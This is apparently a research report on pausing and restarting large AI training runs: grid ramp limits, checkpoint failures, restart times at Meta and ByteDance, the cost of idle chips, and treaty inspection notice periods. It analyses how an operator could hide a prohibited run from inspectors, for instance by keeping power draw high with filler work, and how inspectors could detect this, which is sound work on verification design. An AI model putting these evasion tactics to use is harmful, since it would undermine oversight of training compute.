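When a synchronous training run stops, the cluster's power demand drops almost at once. An NVIDIA H100 GPU uses up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them use up to 70 megawatts, not counting the rest of the servers and the cooling. Meta's Llama 3 report describes instant swings of tens of megawatts when all the GPUs waited for a checkpoint, or when the whole job started or shut down, and calls this an ongoing challenge for larger models.

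Power stations can't reduce their output as quickly as demand drops in such a case. According to NVIDIA, they need 1 to 90 minutes to respond to a large change in demand. Until they do, the grid has more power than it can use.

AESO, the grid operator in the Canadian province of Alberta, explains the danger in its June 2026 guide for data centres. When a large amount of demand disappears, surplus power flows out through the lines to neighbouring grids. If it overloads those lines, they can disconnect. The frequency inside Alberta then rises above its normal 60 hertz, power stations may shut down to protect themselves, and the failure can spread.

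The guide requires that no single fault remove more demand at once than the grid can withstand, which is 200 MW in its worked example. It also limits ordinary changes in demand to 10 MW per minute. At that rate, a 50 MW cluster needs 5 minutes to go from full power to zero, a 150 MW site needs 15 minutes, and a 1,000 MW site needs an hour and 40 minutes. The guide's largest example, 2,000 MW, would need more than three hours.

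Alberta's figures are only an example, because other grids have different rules. *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026) notes that the limits depend on which power stations a region has. A utility may also set the limit as a share of the site's contracted power per second, in which case a large site needs no more time than a small one. The rules are also still being written. NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid, began work on standards for large computing sites in March 2026.

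Data centres can slow the fall in power use in several ways. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse et al., 2025), by engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, examines three: extra calculations run only to use power, limits built into the GPUs, and energy storage in the racks.

NVIDIA has built such limits into its GB200 systems. The operator can set how fast a GPU's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level, and a delay before power starts to fall. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes a software alternative, a small program that runs continuously beside the training job and uses power when the job's own draw drops. It can use up to 800 watts, presumably per GPU.

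Batteries instead absorb the surplus power. If a site's demand instantly falls by *P* but the grid allows a decline of at most *r* per unit of time, the battery must absorb *P*²/(2*r*) of energy. For a 150 MW drop and a limit of 10 MW per minute, this is about 19 MWh. The drop will usually be smaller because part of the site keeps running.

*Inference as Flexibility* (Liang, 2026) simulated a 150 MW site in which training used at most 52.5 MW and serving finished models to users took up to 45 MW. Without any control, both starting and stopping training broke Alberta's limit. Liang then had the serving machines compensate by changing how many requests they processed together. This worked better for starts than for stops, because the serving machines can use less power when training starts, but are already near their maximum when training stops and they need to use more. With this method alone,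 the site still exceeded the limit for 33 seconds when training stopped, whereas a battery alone prevented any violation. The simulation scaled up measurements from 64 GPUs, so it is more useful for understanding the mechanism than for predicting how a real cluster would behave.

Reducing power gradually does not lengthen the suspension time, because the GPUs can use power without training anything. An operator under a strict limit can stop the run at once and run filler calculations or other work while the power comes down. So an hour after its last training step, a site may still be drawing hundreds of megawatts. High power use when inspectors arrive therefore does not prove that training was under way. If the operator moves the machines straight to other work, power use does not have to fall at all. A grid operator's meter would still record the change, which is one reason power records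 are useful for detecting training.

### When a save fails

Saves sometimes fail, more often because of congestion or poor coordination than because data is lost. On a large cluster, thousands of machines write many files at the same moment, and each file needs an entry in the storage system's index. The machine that keeps the index can become overloaded even when the disks have plenty of capacity. Wan, Han and colleagues found that ByteDance's storage system delayed saves by joining the uploaded pieces of files one after another. After the engineers changed this and removed some unnecessary checks, the longest delay for a single file fell from 3 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

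The machines also need a plan for which of them writes which data. Making this plan took 62 seconds for the model with 405 billion parameters on 8,960 GPUs. This normally happens only once per session, because the plan stays the same, but it might delay a run that has to stop soon after a restart. At this scale the usual communication software sometimes froze during the planning or ran out of GPU memory. ByteDance replaced it with a system in which machines report through a tree of intermediaries, because direct messages from tens of thousands of processes overwhelmed the coordinator. If machines wait too long for each other, the whole training job can crash.

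A full disk is a more ordinary problem. Wan, Liu and colleagues list 2,755 cases of insufficient disk space in three months at ByteDance (5% of all incidents) and 1,104 errors in the main storage system. Not all of these will have happened during a save. The report on the 16-GPU job recommends checking for free space before training starts, as part of a set of tests that takes under three seconds. An operator planning a pause can make the same check before the final save.

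Failed saves are easy for the operator to notice. ByteDance's software counts a checkpoint as complete only after checking that every part has arrived, and it records how long each machine spends on each stage. Slow machines and repeated uploads show up on a chart of the cluster, and unusually slow writes trigger an alert. ByteDance also keeps all its earlier checkpoints, moving the older ones to slower disks. If the final save fails, the operator can therefore spend a few more minutes trying again, or give up the work done since the last good checkpoint. A ten-minute stop would become one of several hours only if the storage were completely out of service, and even then the operator could go back to the last good checkpoint.

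Saves can also be detected from storage activity. *From Detection to Recovery* identifies them by bursts in which the cluster writes more than 20 GB/s, and Lockwood reconstructed the save times of 40 runs without access to the GPUs. A final save just before an inspection would look like any other burst, except that it would be off schedule and no more bursts would follow.

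## Restarting the run

With about 100,000 GPUs, an operator can resume a run in roughly 10 minutes if it has kept the machines, and probably in about 15 if it has to get them back from other jobs. These times are based on crashes and short stops rather than pauses of several days. Faulty machines can stretch a restart to hours. If the operator saved a complete checkpoint, training can continue exactly as it would have without the pause.

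### From idle machines to the first step

A restart begins with getting machines and ends with the first training step. Salpekar and colleagues timed the stages at several cluster sizes, the largest with about 98,000 GPUs.

In a cold restart, Meta's system ends the job, returns all the GPUs to the company's internal cloud and requests them again. This can take up to five minutes. In a warm restart, the job keeps its working machines and replaces broken ones from a small reserve, which is much quicker.

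The communication software then has to connect the GPUs before training begins. This took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, although Meta had already modified the software to start faster. A cluster six times as large took twelve times as long. At that rate of growth, 200,000 GPUs would need almost nine minutes, though a projection from two measurements could easily be wrong.

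Starting the software, checking the machines and loading the checkpoint take about the same time on a large cluster as on a small one. At ByteDance, Wan, Han and colleagues measured 129 seconds to load the checkpoint of the 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs and 51 seconds to save it. One likely reason is that the operator saves a single copy of the parameters, but each of the run's 70 replicas needs a copy to start. To avoid reading 70 full copies from storage, ByteDance's software has each replica read a different part and pass it to the others over the fast links between GPUs. Training also has to wait for the whole load, whereas most of a save happens in the background.

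Even a small model can load slowly. An image model with 7 billion parameters took 266 seconds to load on 1,488 GPUs. The cause was probably the training data held in memory for the next batches, which slows both loading and saving.

The first training step takes several minutes instead of the usual 20 seconds, because the software has to read the next few batches into memory, compile the model's calculations into GPU instructions, and prepare the components that write checkpoints. Later steps reuse all of this work. In Meta's cold restarts, the length of the first step varied a lot, probably because the software had more to rebuild.

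Salpekar and colleagues put the whole restart at up to 10 minutes with around 100,000 GPUs. This is probably for a warm restart, because making the connections and running the first step take about 200 seconds each. That leaves a little over three minutes for everything else, and getting machines for a cold restart can take longer than that. A cold restart would then take about 15 minutes. Meta did not have the resources to repeat tests on so many GPUs, so either figure could be off by a few minutes.

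### What restarts cost a run that fails often

Losing ten minutes to a restart is trivial after a single inspection but serious if the run has to restart after every failure. Salpekar and colleagues expect a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs. If each restart took 10 of those minutes, only 8 would remain for training, so the effective training time would be 44%.

That failure rate may be too pessimistic. An earlier Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. With eight GPUs in each server, the same rate would mean about 28 interruptions a day on 98,000 GPUs, or one every 50 minutes. The run would then make progress about 80% of the time. Meta's Llama 3 run had a failure rate between these two, equivalent to one failure every half hour at this scale.

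However, the 44% leaves out the work a run has to repeat after a crash. *PHOENIX* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calculates that repeating it would take about 17 minutes on average if the run saved to durable storage every 100 steps, as Meta's system does. An operator whose run crashed every 18 minutes would have to save much more often to make any progress.

### Restarting one replica at a time

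When a GPU broke, Meta restarted only the replica that contained it. The other replicas detected the failure when that replica's gradients stopped arriving. They waited 60 seconds, about the length of three normal steps, before continuing without it.

The usual communication software cannot drop a member in this way. It runs on the GPUs, which are good at moving data but poor at complicated logic, such as working out which links to close and which errors to ignore. Meta wrote its own software for exchanging gradients between replicas. It runs this logic on the servers' CPUs and uses the GPUs to move the data, and it is about as fast as the usual software.

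A failure can interrupt the exchange after only some GPUs have received the combined gradients. Each remaining replica therefore checks whether all of its own GPUs have them. If so, it applies the update and moves on. Otherwise it discards the gradients and repeats the step.

Meanwhile, the failed replica gets a replacement machine and restarts all its GPUs. Suppose it stopped at step 96 and is ready again when the others are about to begin step 100. While the healthy replicas compute their gradients for step 100, the returning replica copies the parameters and optimizer state from the end of step 99 directly from them, instead of loading a checkpoint from storage. This is safe because the parameters do not change until the end of the step. The returning replica then contributes a gradient of zero, receives the combined gradient of the others, and applies the same update as they do. All replicas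 are now identical, and the returning replica trains as usual from step 101.

Salpekar and colleagues tested this once at full scale, with 12 replicas of 8,192 GPUs each in four buildings. When they killed one replica, training stalled for about three minutes, twice as long as they expected. A system that smooths changes in power use caused 45 seconds of the delay, because all 98,000 GPUs had stopped at once, and a software bug caused another 45. When the replica rejoined, training stalled for about 100 more seconds, partly because of the slow first step.

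The measured stalls therefore add up to about 4 minutes and 40 seconds. Meta's published figure of three minutes assumes that its fixes for the power system and the bug work, which it had not yet confirmed at full scale. With a failure every 18 minutes, the run would train at full speed for 8 minutes, stall for 3, and train with 11 of its 12 replicas for the remaining 7:

(8 + 7 × 11/12) ÷ 18 = 80%

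With the measured stalls, the result is 72%. Both are far better than 44%.

The same method would let a run continue while a whole building is out of service. If the 12 replicas were spread evenly over the four buildings, the run would keep about three quarters of its speed.

Meta also found a way to rehearse restarts without using the cluster. Its engineers ran the training software on ordinary CPUs that imitated the GPUs but skipped the calculations. In this simulation, the replicas initially took 9 seconds to agree on which of them were healthy. The engineers cut this to 0.7 seconds, and this step later took the same time on the real cluster. An operator could use the same method to practise a planned restart and find many software problems in advance, but not GPU faults.

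### Keeping the machines ready

The best evidence on planned stops comes from ByteDance, where Wan, Liu and colleagues timed restarts after engineers had changed the training code. These stops are more like a pause for an inspection than crashes are. A full restart cleared the job's records, assigned all the machines again and reinstalled the software, while a restart in place kept the machines and their software and replaced only the code.

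| GPUs | Full restart | Restart in place |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 454 seconds | 46 seconds |
| 4,096 | 545 seconds | 51 seconds |
| 8,192 | 635 seconds | 54 seconds |
| 16,384 | 768 seconds | 65 seconds |

Timing stopped when the job resumed, so these times probably leave out most of the slow first step. Each doubling of the cluster added between 90 and 133 seconds to a full restart. If that continued, a full restart on 100,000 GPUs would take 17 to 19 minutes, a little more than the estimate from Meta's figures. A restart in place took hardly any longer as the cluster grew.

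ByteDance also keeps a few spare machines that have passed their health checks and have the software installed. They wait in a low-power mode until a running job needs them. The engineers use the daily failure rate of a single machine to calculate how many are likely to fail at the same time, and keep enough spares to cover 99% of cases. A job on 1,024 machines needs four spares.

With these methods, a run on 9,600 GPUs reached an effective training time of up to 97% over three months. The system handled 175 incidents during that run, 20 of which were deliberate restarts to change code or data. A second run on the same cluster had 31 deliberate restarts in one month.

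### Restarts within seconds

Two research systems from 2026 are faster still, but were tested on far fewer GPUs. *Leto* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2026) deals with crashes that leave the hardware usable, for example after a brief network fault. Normally the parameters and optimizer state disappear from GPU memory when the training process crashes. In Leto, a separate process owns that memory, so the data survives. A second copy of the training software waits on the same GPUs with its connections already set up and takes over when the first crashes.

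On clusters with up to 72 GPUs, Leto recovered in 6 to 19 seconds. For one model on 64 GPUs, it took 19 seconds, while the best alternative took 88, including 53 spent repeating lost work. The waiting copy uses some GPU memory, and Leto shuts down part or all of it when training needs the space. In one test, this increased recovery time from 26 seconds to as much as 52.

How much Leto would help depends on what share of crashes leave the hardware usable. Kim and colleagues cite 23% from 19 large jobs at ByteDance and 73% from a study of 256 GPUs. They also simulated a cluster of 131,072 GPUs with a failure every 10 minutes and found that training would make progress more than 95% of the time. But the simulation assumed that the hardware survived every failure, and nobody has run Leto on a cluster of that size.

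PHOENIX also handles machines that break permanently. During every training step, each machine copies its share of the run to its own host memory and sends its optimizer state to another machine. If a machine fails, a spare replaces it. The spare gets the parameters from another replica and the optimizer state from the copy, and the run repeats at most one step. Xie and colleagues measured a recovery time of 17 seconds on 32 GPUs and 30 seconds on 512, compared with an average of 150 seconds for a restart from a checkpoint. Recovery time was about the same for models with between 0.6 and 50 billion parameters.

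Rebuilding the connections took most of PHOENIX's recovery time. In Meta's tests, connection time grew faster than cluster size, so PHOENIX would probably need minutes rather than seconds to recover with 100,000 GPUs.

| System | GPUs in the test | Cause of the restart | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, whole run | about 98,000 | failure | up to 10 minutes |
| Meta, one replica | about 98,000 | failure | 3 minutes, plus 100 seconds on rejoining |
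| ByteRobust, full restart | 16,384 | code change | 12.8 minutes |
| ByteRobust, in place | 16,384 | code change | 65 seconds |
| PHOENIX | 512 | failure | 30 seconds |
| Leto | up to 72 | failure | 6 to 19 seconds |

Leto and PHOENIX are of little use for a pause of several days, because both rely on data in the machines' memory. An operator could leave the data there and let the machines idle, but one with something to hide would not want inspectors to find a training run still loaded.

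### Restarting on a different number of GPUs

An operator may restart a run with fewer or more machines than before. A checkpoint consists of thousands of pieces, divided to fit a particular arrangement of GPUs. If the arrangement changes, the software has to divide the data differently.

ByteDance used to rearrange checkpoints with a separate program that downloaded the checkpoint and uploaded the rearranged version. This took 31 minutes on average when a training run had to resume. The company's newer software rearranges the data while loading it. The checkpoint records where each piece belongs in the complete model, so each GPU can find and read only the parts it needs.

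Wan, Han and colleagues tested this with a model of 70 billion parameters:

| GPUs before the stop | GPUs after | Load time |
|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 2,400 | 72 seconds |
| 2,400 | 4,800 | 401 seconds |
| 4,800 | 4,800 | 84 seconds |
| 4,800 | 2,400 | 116 seconds |

The training data caused the delay in the slow case. Loading the parameters and optimizer state alone onto twice as many GPUs took only 62 seconds. Most of the remaining time was spent dividing up the text waiting in memory.

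Even the slowest of these loads took less than seven minutes, so a changed number of GPUs is only a minor inconvenience. Such changes are also common, and ByteDance counted 1,870 cases in six months in which a training run resumed with a different arrangement.

### Machines that fail on restart

A restart can introduce new faults. The scheduler may assign machines that already work poorly, and if the job crashes right after a code change, the engineers are unsure whether the new code or the new machines caused the crash.

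Finding one bad machine among thousands is difficult because a synchronous run stops or slows down everywhere at once. Meta's software looks for the GPUs that all the others are waiting for, and each search takes under 5 seconds. Salpekar and colleagues tested it on about 1,500 faults they deliberately caused in smaller jobs. It identified the right server in 97.8% of cases and narrowed the search to a few candidates in the rest.

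ByteDance locates faults less precisely to save time. If its software can trace a fault only to a group of machines that work closely together, it removes the whole group, typically eight machines of which one or two are faulty. If the software finds no fault, it retries the run, and if that fails, it goes back to an older version of the code. Across 19 large jobs, removing machines after automatic checks resolved 33% of failures, retrying resolved 23%, and going back to older code resolved 9%.

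Most faults of this kind delay a restart by minutes. In the two production runs that Wan, Liu and colleagues studied, the most common type of GPU error took 93 seconds on average, and at most 10 minutes, to resolve once the software had located it.

### Faults in the numbers

Some faulty GPUs produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The errors spread to every replica when the run combines its gradients. The first visible sign may be that the loss, which measures how wrong the model's predictions are, suddenly jumps or becomes NaN ("not a number"), the value computers return for an undefined result.

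Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs had 37 interruptions of this type. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but each investigation took between several hours and several days. In one case, 32 neighbouring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped by more than 10 million. The engineers worked out which server held those parameters and found the fault there. At ByteDance, NaN values took an average of 71 minutes to resolve and two hours at most, although one earlier case required more than eight hours of testing. NVIDIA's diagnostic tool finds only about 70% of such faults in ByteDance's clusters.

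For the hardest cases, which were only about 1% of failures, ByteDance repeats a small version of the training job on different groups of machines. With 24 machines, numbered 0 to 23, the engineers might first form six groups of four neighbours and find that the group with machines 12 to 15 produces a wrong result. They then form new groups from every sixth machine, and the group with machines 1, 7, 13 and 19 produces a wrong result. Only machine 13 is in both groups, so it must be faulty. Two rounds are enough if only one machine is faulty, which in ByteDance's experience is usually true.

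The training method itself can also go wrong. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes two occasions when the loss began to rise. The first came about 8 trillion word fragments into training, after the developers began adding up some gradients less precisely to save time. They returned to an earlier checkpoint and restored the old method. The second came at around 16 trillion, and they never found the cause. The problem did not recur when they went back to a checkpoint at about 15 trillion and immediately began lowering the learning rate. Going back meant repeating about 1 trillion fragments, a twentieth of the whole run, which they also shortened to 20 trillion.

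A pause does not cause hardware faults of this kind or mistakes in the training method. But an operator may run into one by chance when restarting, and a fault that takes days to find would delay the return to normal training by days.

### When the pause lasts for days

A planned pause avoids much of the delay that a crash causes, because the operator does not have to notice a failure, find its cause or repeat lost work. The pause also leaves plenty of time to test machines. If idle servers developed faults at the same rate per server as interruptions occurred in Meta's job on 32,000 GPUs, more than 50 out of about 12,000 servers would develop faults in two days. The real number should be lower, since many interruptions have nothing to do with broken hardware. Either way, the operator could find and replace the faulty servers before the restart.

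The difficulties come from what happens to the machines while the run is suspended. If they have been assigned to other jobs, the operator needs a cold restart and may have to stop those jobs or wait for them to finish. If the machines have been off, some may not start properly. No published timings cover this case, because all the tests began with machines that had been running shortly before. An estimate for a cluster that has been off for days therefore has to allow for unexpected problems, and an hour or two seems more prudent than 15 minutes.

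Limits on how fast a site may change its power demand can delay a restart, though they do not delay a stop. Under Alberta's limit, a 1,000 MW site that starts from zero needs an hour and 40 minutes to reach full power. The operator could start the software while the power rises, so the two delays would partly overlap. A site that does other work during the pause already draws most of the power it needs and hardly has to wait.

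These delays are small compared with a long pause. A 15-minute restart adds about half a percent to the training time lost in a two-day pause, and a two-hour restart adds about 4%. A slow restart matters much more if the pause lasts just a few hours, so an operator who expects frequent short visits has a good reason to keep the machines ready.

### Whether a pause changes the model

The saved numbers do not change in storage, so the only risk is that the operator saves or restores them incorrectly. To test for this, engineers compare the loss before and after a restart. If they repeat a step from the same checkpoint on the same text, the loss should be the same.

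Wan, Han and colleagues made this comparison in a production run of a model with 175 billion parameters on 2,080 GPUs. The run stopped and resumed several times over several days, and the loss matched exactly each time. This is strong evidence that the restarts were correct, but not quite proof that every parameter was identical, because the loss is a single number computed using all of them.

In a harsher test, Leto's developers trained a model for 100 steps and, every 10 steps, killed one process in the middle of an update and made part of the memory unreadable. The loss still matched that of a run without failures. When they switched off the part of the system that repairs half-finished updates, the loss went wrong one step after the first failure and then became NaN. Some restart mistakes therefore show up almost immediately, but subtler ones, such as a wrong position in the training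 data, may not.

A resumed run can exactly match an uninterrupted one only if it uses the same arrangement of GPUs. A different arrangement adds the gradients in a different order, which gives a slightly different sum because computers round the result of every addition. The run then gradually drifts from the course it would otherwise have taken, much as it does when it loses the state of its random-number generators. This drift does not make the model worse. In ByteDance's tests with a 13-billion-parameter model, the loss continued smoothly after changes of arrangement.

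Larger disturbances also seem to do little damage. Salpekar and colleagues trained several small models on 256 GPUs and repeatedly removed one or three replicas, sometimes for thousands of steps. The loss temporarily fluctuated more, but they could not distinguish the final results from those of normal training. Repeating the comparison at full scale was too expensive for them, so the evidence for frontier models is indirect.

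A pause leaves little trace in the usual record of training, a curve of the loss at each step. The step count does not advance while the run is stopped, so after an exact restart the curve continues without a break. ByteDance's engineers may go back a few steps after a manual restart to check that the loss matches, which leaves a small overlap in the curve. But overlaps and restarts are too common to be suspicious. One ByteDance job on 1,000 GPUs consisted of 28 separate stretches of training in 10 days.

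The time at which each step finished is much more revealing than the step number. Ordinary restarts take minutes, or occasionally hours, so a two-day gap stands out in any log that records these times. Inspectors who request training records should ask for the times as well as the step numbers, and compare the times with a source outside the operator's control, such as a power meter.

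## What it costs to leave a large cluster idle

Leaving 100,000 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips idle costs about $500,000 an hour at late-2026 rental prices, or a little under half that based on what a large owner pays for them. A two-hour pause is trivial for a frontier run. A pause of four and a half days makes a 90-day run 5% longer, and a developer in a close race might care far more about the delay than the money.

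The cost of a pause is a simple product:

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours paused

hours paused = lead time + inspectors' stay + resume time

This assumes that the operator stops training at the first warning and so loses the whole lead time. The suspension time isn't counted separately because the save happens during the lead time. An operator confident in how long suspension takes could train until shortly before the inspectors arrive and lose much less, but it would risk the inspectors coming early or the save failing.

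The idle cost of a pause covers only the chips that stop, so the pause costs less if the training software can drop the replicas in the inspected building and keep training on the others, as Meta's can.

### What a chip-hour costs in late 2026

*NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*, a data sheet from SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the chip industry, puts the cost of owning a GB300 at $2.31 an hour for a large cloud company. This covers the server, power, building space and the cost of capital. The retail rental price is $5.00 an hour. Older chips cost less to own. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek R1 · Performance per Dollar* gives $1.86 an hour for a GB200, $1.73 for a B200 and $1.17 for an H100.

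Advertised rental prices can be well above what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) compares two measures from mid-October. Customers paid $2.74 an hour for an H100, according to an index of transactions, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, 29% more. Retail prices for newer chips may exceed what customers pay by a similar margin. In an article on the cost of checkpoints, NVIDIA uses $4.40 as a typical on-demand price for its Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300.

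SpaceX, which rents out very large clusters, charges much more. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post from the end of November, reports that the company cut its price for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, presumably per chip, as Anthropic returned chips. A frontier run needs tens of thousands of chips on one fast network, so the price of single servers may not reflect what such a cluster is worth.

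| Chip | Kind of price | Per chip-hour | 100,000 chips for an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | owner's cost | $1.17 | $117,000 |
| H100 | rental, actual transactions | $2.74 | $274,000 |
| GB300 | owner's cost | $2.31 | $231,000 |
| Blackwell | rental, on demand | $4.40 | $440,000 |
| GB300 | rental, retail | $5.00 | $500,000 |
| Blackwell | rental, SpaceX | about $11 | about $1.1 million |

Rental prices also change quickly. According to TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%*, a Chinese news item that cites the data company Silicon Data, the spot rental price of a B200 rose 28% between May and November 2026. Prices rose 22% for 12-month contracts and 14% for 24-month contracts. Yet The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply in recent weeks. Both can be true if prices rose until the autumn and then began to fall.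 Any dollar figure could therefore be out of date within months, but the share of a run that a pause takes up does not depend on prices.

### Three lengths of pause

Suppose a developer trains on 100,000 GB300 chips for 90 days, or 2,160 hours. The run costs $1.08 billion at $5.00 per chip-hour, or about $500 million at the owner's cost of $2.31. The three pauses considered here range from a brief visit to a long one. The longest combines a day's notice with the 84 hours on site that the Chemical Weapons Convention allows for a challenge inspection.

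| Pause | Cost at $5.00 | Cost at $2.31 | Share of a 90-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | $1.0 million | $0.5 million | 0.09% |
| 24 hours | $12 million | $5.5 million | 1.1% |
| 108 hours | $54 million | $25 million | 5.0% |

These figures exclude the cost of restarting. At the rental price, a 15-minute restart adds $125,000 to each pause. If the cluster has been off for days and takes two hours to restart, that adds $1 million.

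At SpaceX's price of about $11 per GPU-hour, the longest pause would cost nearly $120 million. On 16,000 H100s, roughly the size of Meta's Llama 3 cluster, it would cost less than $5 million at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

### Money already spent and electricity saved

Most of the owner's cost is money already spent. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a typical one-gigawatt (GW) data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip, and $0.9 billion a year to run. Epoch AI spreads the initial investment over the life of the equipment, then adds a return on the capital and the running costs. The total is $8.5 billion a year, or $8.5 million per megawatt, and running costs make up only about a tenth of it.

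For a chip that uses as much power as a GB300, this works out at roughly $2 an hour, close to SemiAnalysis's $2.31. The two estimates are not fully independent, because Epoch AI takes its server prices from SemiAnalysis.

A pause saves only some of the electricity. Epoch AI assumes a price of 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour, servers that run at 71% of capacity on average, and another 14% for cooling and other overheads. On those assumptions, electricity for the one-gigawatt site costs about $590 million a year, or 7% of the site's yearly cost.

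In the worked example, each GB300 uses 2.12 kilowatts, including its share of the server, network and cooling. Together, the 100,000 chips use 212 megawatts, which costs about $17,700 an hour. Switching everything off for 108 hours would save at most $1.9 million of the owner's $25 million. Leaving the servers on for a quick restart would save less, because idle servers still use power.

The other costs continue whether or not the chips are training. Staff have to be paid, and the chips lose value as newer ones come out. The faster they lose value, the more an idle hour costs. In Epoch AI's model, the yearly cost of the site rises to about $13 billion if the chips and other IT equipment last three years, and falls to about $7 billion if they last seven.

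Strictly speaking, a pause costs the owner the value of what the chips would have produced in those hours. Money already spent doesn't count, because the owner would have spent it anyway. The owner's cost is still a reasonable lower estimate of the lost value, since a company that expected less from its chips would not have bought them. The rental price is often a better estimate, but it can be too high or too low.

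### When the chips do other work

The rental price overstates the loss if the chips can do something useful and permitted during the pause. They could answer users' questions with a finished model, for example, or test models that the developer has already trained. If this work is worth a share *v* of what training would have been worth, the cost falls to

cost = number of chips × price per chip-hour × hours paused × (1 − *v*)

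With *v* at 80%, the 108-hour pause costs $11 million instead of $54 million. A developer that is short of chips for its users might lose almost no money, but the run still finishes four and a half days late.

The value of *v* depends on how much other work is waiting. A company cannot count on user demand rising enough to occupy an extra 100,000 chips at a few hours' notice, and at night it may already have more serving capacity than it needs. Testing models or producing training data is more flexible, because the developer decides when to do it. Companies that already move chips between jobs, as DeepSeek does with its interruptible scheduler, should find it easier to switch to other work.

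If an agreement requires the chips to be switched off during an inspection, *v* is zero and the operator bears the full cost.

### When a delay costs more than the chips

The rental price measures the cost of replacing the lost hours. Suppose the 108-hour pause comes halfway through the run. To finish on the original date, the developer must do 45 days of training in the remaining 40.5 days, which takes about 11% more chips. Renting 11,100 more chips for 40.5 days at $5.00 an hour each costs $54 million, the same as the formula gives.

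This only works if the developer can find the chips and connect them to the run, which may not be possible in a tight market. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from earlier in 2026, compares trying to rent a cluster to trying to buy drugs. By late November supply had loosened, so the lost hours were probably easier to replace. But spare chips on the other side of the country are of little use to an ordinary synchronous run, and a developer with a secret run would also have to explain why it suddenly needs them.

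A developer that cannot buy replacement computing time releases its model later. In the example, each day of idle chips costs $12 million at the rental price. If releasing the model a day earlier is worth more than that, the rental price understates the loss. A model that brings in $4.4 billion a year earns $12 million a day, and a successful frontier model could easily earn more. Some of that income is only postponed, though. The developer loses it permanently only if the model has a fixed useful life or customers go elsewhere in the meantime.

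In a race, a few days could decide who is first, and being first might be worth much more than a few days' income. The developer may also need the finished model to help build the next one, which would then be delayed too. To a government that expects a military advantage, $54 million hardly matters. It is about 0.1% of Epoch AI's estimate of the cost of building a one-gigawatt site.

In a race, a delay for inspections does less harm if it holds up every competitor equally, because nobody falls behind. A side that pauses a secret run while a rival keeps training falls behind by the full length of the delay.

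### Downtime that developers already accept

Large runs lose a good deal of time even without inspections. Meta's job on about 32,000 GPUs lost 3 to 5% of its GPU time to failures and restarts, which Salpekar and colleagues regard as working fine. Over 90 days, that is 65 to 108 hours. One long inspection would delay such a run by about as much as the upper end of that range.

The 32,000-GPU job was interrupted about nine times a day and lost only about 5 to 8 minutes each time, on average. Salpekar and colleagues list 678 interruptions. Faults in the GPUs' memory caused 23% of them, and server maintenance caused 42, or 6%.

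Saving can also waste time if the operator does it badly. Using the idle-cost formula, NVIDIA estimates that pausing for saves would cost more than $200,000 a month for a 405-billion-parameter model on 128 Blackwell chips. The example assumes that the chips stop during every save and that a 15-minute save starts every 30 minutes, so they are idle half the time. This is close to a worst case, because the assumed storage is at least ten times slower than what Lockwood found in large runs, and a competent operator would save in the background.

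At 100,000 GPUs the losses are much larger. Even with its redesigned software, Meta reached only 80% effective training time. At that rate, a 90-day run loses 18 days, as much as four 108-hour inspections would take. Meta accepted this loss because its engineers could not reduce it further, but it suggests that a developer with no better option will go ahead with a run that loses a fifth of its time.

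Inspections add to the time lost to failures, but the two overlap a little. A run that makes progress only 80% of the time would have done about 86 hours of useful training during a 108-hour pause. The operator can also use the pause for maintenance that would otherwise interrupt the run later.

In August 2026, OpenAI deliberately paused some of its training for two weeks (336 hours), three times as long as the longest pause in the example. A company trying to hide a run from inspectors may weigh the loss from a pause differently, but OpenAI could evidently afford to stop for much longer than most inspections last.

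### When repeated pauses start to hurt

A single pause is affordable at any of these lengths. The burden grows with the number of inspections during a run:

| Length of each pause | One pause | Four pauses | Ten pauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 0.09% | 0.4% | 0.9% |
| 24 hours | 1.1% | 4.4% | 11% |
| 108 hours | 5.0% | 20% | 50% |

Each figure is the time lost as a share of the 90 days of training. Ten short visits delay the run by less than one full day in total, which an operator could easily mistake for the effect of a slightly worse month of hardware faults. Four long visits extend the run from 90 days to 108 and cost $216 million at $5.00 per chip-hour. Ten long visits extend it to 135 days and cost $540 million.

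The delay is longer if inspections continue at the same rate until the run finishes. If the run is paused for a share *s* of calendar time, 90 days of training take 90/(1 − *s*) days. With a 108-hour pause every nine calendar days, *s* is one half, and the run takes 180 days instead of 135.

Nearly all of the loss comes from the warning and the visit. For one long inspection, at $5.00 per chip-hour, it breaks down as follows:

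| Part of the pause | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 24 hours | $12 million |
| Inspectors' stay | 84 hours | $42 million |
| Restart | 15 minutes | $0.1 million |

Cutting the restart time from 15 minutes to one minute would save the operator about $117,000, while having the inspectors leave a day earlier would save $12 million. Faster checkpoints and restarts therefore barely reduce the cost of a long inspection, though a two-hour restart would double the cost of a two-hour pause.

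Inspection designers can therefore make pausing expensive mainly by making visits longer or more frequent. The cost falls mostly on operators running prohibited training, because those whose training is permitted can leave it running during a visit. If the rules require every chip to stand idle, an honest operator loses as much money as a dishonest one and will probably push for short, infrequent inspections.

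## How much warning inspected sites get

Existing treaties give an inspected country anywhere from no notice to a week's notice. The site often gets much more warning than that, because some notice periods end when the inspectors land in the country. A team looking for chemical weapons must announce its visit at least 12 hours before it reaches the airport, but the host can lawfully keep it out of an undeclared site for another four and a half days. Several proposals for inspecting AI data centres don't specify a notice period. The most detailed draft requires access within 24 hours.

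### From request to entry

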